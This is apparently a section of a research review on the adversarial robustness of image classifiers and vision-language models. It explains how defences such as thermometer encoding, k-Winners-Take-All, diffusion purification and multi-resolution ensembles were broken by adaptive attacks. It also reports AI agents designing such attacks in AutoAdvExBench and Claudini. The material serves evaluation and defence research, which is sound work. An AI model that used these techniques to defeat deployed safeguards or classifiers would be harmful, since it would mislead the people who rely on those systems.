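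Deep networks behave similarly. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues altered images heavily to fool robust networks and found that the images took on visible features of the wrong class. Santurkar and colleagues went further in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), generating pictures of objects by raising a robust classifier's confidence in a class step by step. They started from random images with the same average and variation as that class's photographs, so the search began closer to its goal.

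A search that starts from plain static is a harder test. When Salvatore and colleagues ran such searches on their 18 CIFAR-10 networks, only two of the 180 combinations of network and class failed to reach 90% confidence. These were "dog" on one robust network and "horse" on the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues. Searches on the most robust networks produced a few recognisable animals, but the other images looked like noise.

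Robust networks typically have only 60% to 70% confidence in photographs that they label correctly. The static therefore had higher confidence than a typical photograph, and any confidence threshold low enough to accept that photograph would also accept the static. The two failed searches may mean that those networks confidently label few images as a dog or a horse, but a different search could still succeed.

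Adversarial training made the static harder to turn into a fooling image. On the networks with the smallest class regions, the search covered a squared distance of about 600. Two unrelated patches of static are typically separated by a squared distance of 512, so the search had to replace the original noise almost completely.

The images also became less like pure noise, even when nobody could recognise an object in them. In natural photographs, broad shapes and gradual shading account for much more of the variation than fine detail. A pattern ten times as fine as another typically has about a hundredth of the power. Images made with an ordinary network had equal power at all scales, like white noise. Those made with robust networks came closer to the balance in photographs but did not reach it. On ImageNet, the robust networks' images showed distinct textures, patches of consistent colour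 and recognisable parts of objects.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, turned the tendency into a quick test of robustness. In 38 systems, including classifiers and models that answer questions about images, they compared the positions of edges in each image with those in the network's gradient. Between two systems of the same kind, the one whose gradient edges matched the image's more closely was also more robust under attack about 84% of the time. Shuffling the gradient's positions greatly weakened this agreement.

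This extends the link between robustness and meaningful gradients to newer models. But a gradient can follow the outline of a dog without showing how to make the image look more like a dog, so the test is weaker evidence of human-like vision than a recognisable generated picture. Higher robust accuracy also did not clearly bring networks closer to human vision in the experiments by Feather and colleagues and by Reznik and colleagues.

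### Large pretrained and multimodal models

Researchers can also apply adversarial training to a model that has already learned from captions. This is much cheaper than starting again, but it can damage what the model learned. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) compares several versions of CLIP on ImageNet:

| Version of CLIP | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Robust accuracy |
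|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 59.69% | 1.15% |
| TeCoA | 34.89% | 18.89% |
| PMG-AFT | 36.12% | 21.43% |
| FARE | 48.79% | 14.00% |

The last three are methods of further adversarial training. FARE trains the image network to keep its outputs close to those of the original CLIP, which preserves more accuracy on ordinary images but adds less robustness. The added robustness may not help with harmless changes either. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on natural variation in images, and robust versions of CLIP did worse than the original in most cases.

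Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that keeping a robust image network close to CLIP limits how robust it can become. They instead used networks adversarially trained from the start on large collections of images and captions. They connected these to a language model and trained the combination to describe images and answer questions. Under strong attacks, its answers were 11.7% more accurate on average than those of models whose robust network was kept close to CLIP. Its captions also scored 28 points higher on CIDEr, which measures similarity to captions written by people.

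When Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training directly to a multimodal model with the ordinary CLIP network, the model became worse on both attacked and unaltered images. The same training raised the accuracy of answers under attack by 4.3% in a model that already had a robust image network. The language model apparently cannot learn to recover visual information that the image network has already lost or distorted.

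The type of earlier training mattered as well as its scale. Malik and colleagues fitted a simple linear map from each robust network's output to CLIP's. Networks trained on large numbers of attacked images with captions kept much of CLIP's ability to recognise new classes, while those trained only on ImageNet kept much less. These tests used altered photographs, so they don't show whether the same models would report objects in static.

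### Outside the trained limit

Adversarial training tests a network only on slightly altered versions of its training images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each can change by up to 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can vary over a range of at most 16/255. The altered versions of 300 million training images would together cover at most one part in 10^3,685 of the space of all possible images. The training does not directly penalise confident labels outside that region, so any change in how the network treats static is a side effect of what it learned near photographs.

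Protection can also fail for images close to the original photograph if the attacker uses a different limit on the changes. One common alternative limits their combined size, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. For CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker who leaves every other value unchanged could therefore change one pixel value by about 128 out of 255, which is 16 times the cap in ordinary adversarial training. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training.

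The protection can be broader, depending partly on the network's design. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) modified several networks whose first stage cut the image into squares, replacing that stage with a few convolutional layers. After adversarial training with a cap on how much each pixel could change, the new networks were more robust to attacks under that cap, and the improvement was even larger for attacks under two kinds of limit not used in training.

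Visible patterns are a harder test. Adversarial training barely reduced the success of the larger patches that Kimhi and colleagues placed at random, though it helped more against smaller ones. It also reduced the effect of the cloudy textures that Co and colleagues added across whole photographs, but one texture still more than doubled the network's error rate.

### How the three views account for the partial success

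If the first view is right, adversarial training should leave most fooling images in place, because the network is trained on altered photographs and not on static. The searches by Salvatore and colleagues support this. But the view does not explain why a search has to change static so much more to fool a robust network, or why the result sometimes resembles an animal. If a network's behaviour far from its training data were arbitrary, there would be no reason for training on altered photographs to improve it.

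The second view explains those changes better. A network that can no longer rely on non-robust features has to use stronger ones, which lowers its accuracy on ordinary photographs and makes its gradients easier to interpret. The same features then affect how it labels static. But most of the static still looks like static after the search, even for the best networks. Their remaining features must be hard to reverse near photographs, but many still do not require anything people would recognise as an object.

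The third view would predict the remaining static, because even the most robust networks have class regions with far more dimensions than photographs. The view also fits the greater distances that searches must cover on those networks. It does not explain why training on photographs would shrink regions that lie mostly among noise. Explaining that probably requires the second view's account of which features the network keeps.

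## Which defences survive strong attacks, and what can be proved?

Researchers can judge a defence by attacking it or by proving that no attack within some limit can succeed. An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a proof gives a lower bound. For one CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard RobustBench, the two bounds nearly meet. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, a proof guarantees that the network labels at least 32.24% of test images correctly, and the best attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%. But it labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The networks with the highest scores have been tested only with attacks, so stronger attacks could lower those scores.

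### Hidden gradients

Most strong attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can pass a test by making the gradient useless, even if the network is as easy to fool as before. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted by a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven relied on hiding the gradient, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

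One of the seven was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.68 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Raising it to 0.71, a change of 0.03 that is within the usual cap of 8/255, turns the seventh digit into a one.

Athalye and colleagues got around such steps by replacing them with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, while still running the image forwards through the real defence. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but it is accurate enough to guide the attack over many iterations. Many defences clean an image before classifying it, for example with JPEG compression. Because the cleaned image looks much like the original, the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the cleaning did nothing.

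Other defences hide the gradient with randomness. If a defence resizes every image at random, a gradient calculated for one size may be wrong for the next. But an attacker can average the gradient over many random sizes, as the makers of the 3D-printed turtle did over many views. A third group passes the image through so many repeated calculations that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large.

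| Defence | What hides the gradient | Accuracy under its designers' attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | Pixel values turned into steps | 50% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the image from clean pieces, and similar methods (ImageNet) | Steps and randomness | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model (CIFAR-10) | A long chain of calculations | 46% | 9% |

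Hiding the gradient can also weaken adversarial training, which works only if the attack used in training finds real weaknesses. A network that combined adversarial training with thermometer encoding appeared to have 80% robust accuracy, but the new attack reduced this to 30%, well below the result for adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training below the level that Mądry and colleagues had claimed.

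Adversarial images made on a different network had already reduced the accuracy of the 80% network to 67%. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so the white-box attack must have been failing. Other warning signs are that one large step works better than many small ones, that random guessing finds adversarial images that a gradient-based attack misses, or that some images are still correctly labelled when the limit on the changes is removed.

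These signs do not identify every case of a hidden gradient, according to *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022), which studied defences that inject random noise into the network. The paper argues against treating a defence as sound because it shows none of the signs, as researchers had begun to do.

### Attacks designed for one defence

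By 2020, the designers of nearly all new defences tested them by trying to attack them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and defeated all of them. The designers had often reused an attack that had worked on an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

The k-Winners-Take-All defence deliberately hides the gradient by keeping only the largest outputs in each layer and setting the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the loss jumps and its slope at any one point is misleading. The designers reported 50.0% robust accuracy for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 slightly different copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps.

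Another defence tried to detect altered photographs by adding random noise and checking how much the class scores changed. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. It worked because the attacks they tried left signs it could detect. Projected gradient descent makes the classifier unusually confident in the wrong class. Attacks that look for the smallest successful change stop just past the class boundary, where a little noise changes the label back.

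Tramèr and colleagues avoided both traces by changing a picture of, say, a dog until its class scores matched those of a real photograph of a cat. The detector caught only 17% of these images. When the attack also averaged over the random noise, the detector caught none, a lower rate than for unaltered photographs, a small share of which it was set to reject by mistake.

A third case is a generative classifier, a type that the first view suggests might be more robust. It drew random numbers each time it classified an image, and it mislabelled the same unaltered digit about 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the digit repeatedly until it was mislabelled. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of an error, 14 attempts give a better than even chance of success. Drawing more random numbers per image fixes this weakness but slows classification.

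Some published defences fail for simpler reasons. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, found a bug in the evaluation code of a defence accepted by a leading security conference. Changing one line reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%.

### AutoAttack and what it misses

Designing a new attack for every defence takes time and skill, so the field also needed a standard test. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, which needs no adjustment by the user. A network passes on an image only if all four of its attacks fail:

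- Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step size. They begin with large steps, halve the step when progress slows, and continue from the best image found so far.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack is a black-box method that makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses 5,000 queries per image.

The two versions of projected gradient descent use different measures of error, because the usual loss can hide the gradient by accident. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a score of 9 and the next two classes 5 and 1. If its designer multiplies every score by 1,000, the ranking stays the same, but the computer rounds the confidence to exactly 100% and the gradient of the loss becomes zero. Croce and Hein's alternative divides the lead of the correct class by the gap between the first and third scores:

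−(9 − 5) / (9 − 1) = −0.5

Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves this ratio unchanged, so the attack still has a gradient to follow.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

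RobustBench lists cases where AutoAttack overestimated robustness. One network with k-Winners-Take-All had a robust accuracy of 18.50% under AutoAttack, but repeating the Square Attack 30 times helped reduce this to 7.40%. Another defence added a stage to an adversarially trained network and scored 71.28%. Adversarial images made on the original network reduced this to 64.20%. The original network's robust accuracy is 66.56%, so the added stage slightly reduced robustness, even though AutoAttack had shown an improvement.

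AutoAttack is also unreliable against diffusion purification, a newer kind of defence that adds noise to an image and then uses an image generator to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of such defences because it could not follow the gradient through the generator. The paper instead used 200 steps of projected gradient descent, averaging each gradient over 20 random runs.

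*TARO* (2026) tested two standard purifiers on CIFAR-10 against the DiffBreak attack, and both had a robust accuracy of 0.0%. DiffBreak makes broad, smooth changes that resemble natural variation in photographs, so the purifier's generator tends to keep them. The attack limits how different the image looks instead of how much each pixel changes, so the result can't be compared with scores at 8/255. It is also slow, and the test used only 64 images in each of three trials. A new purifier proposed in the same paper did much better.

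The mistakes of 2018 still occur. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) tested simple defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages as images. With JPEG compression, the agents' accuracy was 40.0% under an attack that ignored the defence and 8.3% under one designed for it. With added random noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%.

Like adversarial training, these tests use altered versions of ordinary images, so a high AutoAttack score does not show how a network labels static.

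### One defence and its re-evaluation

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a defence inspired by human eyesight. The eye moves constantly and sees most of a scene blurred, so the brain never relies on a single sharp image. Their network likewise receives several versions of each picture at once. For CIFAR-10, the versions are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, each with random noise and small random changes in position, contrast and colour.

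The defence also uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the activity in earlier layers still mostly indicates a dog. They therefore trained a small classifier on each of many layers and combined their predictions.

Averaging the layers' scores would let an attacker win by fooling one layer very strongly. Suppose three layers score "dog" and "car" as 2 and 0, 2 and 0, and 0 and 9. The average is 1.3 for "dog" and 3 for "car", so the one fooled layer decides the label. The combination rule, called CrossMax, first subtracts each layer's highest score from all its scores, which gives 0 and −2, 0 and −2, and −9 and 0. It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from all that class's scores, which changes nothing here. It then takes the median or a nearly highest score for each class. With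 the median, "dog" gets 0 and "car" gets −2, so the label is "dog".

In the first results, the network matched the best adversarially trained networks without any adversarial training. Gradient attacks on it also produced changes that looked like the target class, which many researchers take as a sign of real robustness.

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, showed that the defence's randomness and its way of combining layers hid the gradient. A median, for instance, depends on only one layer at a time, so its gradient does not show how to fool the others. Their first attack brought the accuracy close to zero, but it contained an error. It ran in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the previous round's altered image instead of the original photograph. Each round kept to the cap of 8/255, but together they could change a pixel value by up to 160/255. Fort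 (2025) documented the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, and the attackers acknowledged it. Their corrected attack was weaker but still removed most of the apparent robustness.

| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| First figures, no adversarial training | About 72% | About 48% |
| First figures, with light adversarial training | About 78% | About 51% |
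| Version that Zhang and colleagues tested, before their attack | 62% | 48% |
| The same version, after the corrected attack | 11% | 14% |
| Stronger version, Fort's preliminary figure | Not reported | Over 20% |
| Top-ranked network on RobustBench, April 2026 | 73.71% | 42.66% |

Fort objects that Zhang and colleagues tested a simple demonstration version. The stronger version used 54 layers of a larger network and kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Either way, the defence is more robust than an ordinary network, which has practically no robustness at this limit, but much less robust than adversarial training.

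Fort also argues that some of the remaining errors are reasonable. A lecture audience saw two attacked images, a house that the network labelled "road" and a sea that it labelled "mountain". Choosing from a short list of classes, most people picked the same wrong labels. Two images shown to one audience are weak evidence, but Bartoldson and colleagues also found that some attacks within this limit mislead people. The network had recognisable gradients and still lost most of its accuracy, so such gradients do not guarantee robustness.

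### Language models that break defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate the design of tailored attacks. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether AI agents could now design such attacks. They collected 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a course on evaluating robustness. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images. It breaks the defence if accuracy on its altered images is less than half the accuracy on the originals.

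| Agent | Published defences broken | Simplified defences broken |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

The simplified defences use the same ideas as published ones, so working with untidy research code caused much of the difficulty. In an earlier version of the study, Carlini and colleagues reported that no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library. They also caution that breaking a benchmark implementation does not prove that the original defence is useless, because some implementations are simplified or have poorly chosen settings.

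These results date from the first half of 2025 and almost certainly understate what agents can do in late 2026. No one appears to have published results for newer models on this benchmark. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. If agents become equally good at attacking image classifiers, designers could use them to attack a defence thoroughly before publishing it, and fewer weak defences would go unnoticed for long.

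### Randomized smoothing

A proven defence holds against every attack within the proof's limit, including attacks not yet invented. The most widely used method of getting such a proof for large networks is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, labels the copies with an ordinary classifier, and returns the most common label.

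The guarantee depends on how clearly that label wins. If it receives a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up receives p₂, no change smaller than

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is again the bell-curve point with a share p below it. R limits the combined size of the changes (the square root of the sum of their squares), with pixel values from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.25 and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32.

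The proof works because a small change to the image barely changes the set of noisy copies. The copies of the original and those of the altered image overlap heavily, so the classifier must give most of them the same labels. In the worst case, a change of size r reduces the winner's share from 90% to

Φ(1.28 − r / 0.25)

where Φ turns a point on the bell curve back into a share. A change of 0.1 leaves the winner with at least 81% of the votes, and a change of 0.2 with at least 68%. At 0.32, the guaranteed share reaches 50%, and the runner-up could catch up. The argument never looks inside the classifier, so it applies to a network of any size or design.

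The vote shares are estimated from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Even if 100,000 copies all receive the same label, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the true share is at least 99.993%. With σ = 0.25, this limits the radius to about 0.95. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the image harder to classify.

Cohen and colleagues' classifier correctly labelled 49% of ImageNet test photographs with a guarantee against changes up to a distance of 0.5. This distance is small for a large image. Changing all 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input by one brightness level out of 255 gives a distance of 1.5, and changing each by eight levels gives 12.2. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the guaranteed distances are usually smaller than changes people cannot see, and that no defence yet combines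 proofs, practical robustness and the ability to work on large multimodal systems.

An adversarial patch changes an image far more than the guarantee allows. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 colour values, and changing each by 0.5 gives a distance of √(7,500 × 0.25), or about 43. To cover this distance with vote shares of 90% and 10%, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 34. Pixel values only run from 0 to 1, so that much noise would hide the photograph completely.

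### Proofs against patches

Because an adversarial patch is confined to a small area, a provable defence can work by covering it. *PatchCleanser*, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2021, does this with blank squares called masks. The defender chooses the largest patch size to guard against, then a set of mask positions such that at least one mask completely hides any patch up to that size, wherever the attacker puts it.

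For an image 224 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide covers about 2% of the area and can start in any of 193 columns. A mask 64 pixels wide hides the patch completely for 33 of those columns, so six mask positions are enough for all of them. Covering both directions takes 6 × 6 = 36 masks. The classifier then works as follows:

1. Label the image 36 times, each time with a different mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
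2. If they disagree, take each masked image that received a minority label and add every other mask to it in turn. If its label never changes, return that label.
3. If no minority label survives this test, return the majority label.

Suppose the clean photograph shows a banana, and the classifier labels it "banana" under every possible pair of masks. An attacker then adds a patch designed to make the classifier label the image "toaster". One of the 36 masks hides the patch, and the image with that mask is labelled "banana", so the labels cannot all be "toaster". If "toaster" is in the minority, adding the mask that hides the patch changes the label back to "banana", and "toaster" fails the second test. If "banana" is in the minority, the image with the patch hidden is still labelled "banana" under every second mask, so "banana" passes. The defence returns "banana" in both cases.

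With a patch covering 2% of the image, *PatchCleanser* labelled 83.9% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, and 62.1% had both a correct label and a proof (the certified accuracy). The other correctly labelled photographs had no proof because some pair of masks changes their label, for example by hiding the whole object. The guarantee holds only up to the chosen patch size and, in the version described here, for only one patch, so a larger sticker, or two stickers far apart, could still fool the classifier.

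### A stable label can still be wrong

These proofs guarantee that a label will not change, but not that it is correct. Suppose a classifier is given an image of static and labels 90% of its noisy copies "lion". The smoothing formula gives a radius of 0.32, the same as for a photograph of a lion with the same votes. Static made to fool an ordinary classifier may lose its label when the defence adds noise, but an attacker can average the classifier's confidence over many noisy copies to find static that keeps its label.

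The same applies to proofs of robustness against patches. If a classifier labels an abstract pattern "lion" under every pair of masks, *PatchCleanser* guarantees that no small patch can change that label. Some of the patterns that Nguyen and colleagues evolved might pass this test easily, because they repeat one element many times and the masks would hide only some of the copies.

The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack as a way to break certified defences. The attack makes large but smooth changes to a photograph, such as shifts in colour and shading, until the classifier assigns a wrong label that carries a strong guarantee. These changes go beyond the guaranteed radius around the original photograph, so they do not contradict the proof, but anyone who took the guarantee as a sign that the label was right would be misled.

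Researchers avoid this problem in tests by counting only photographs whose labels they know to be correct. A system in use has no known answers to check against. For a fooling image, a useful guarantee would limit the classifier's confidence, as some detectors provably do for small areas around particular images. A smoothing guarantee for an image of static labelled "lion" instead proves that every image within a distance of 0.32 gets the same wrong label.
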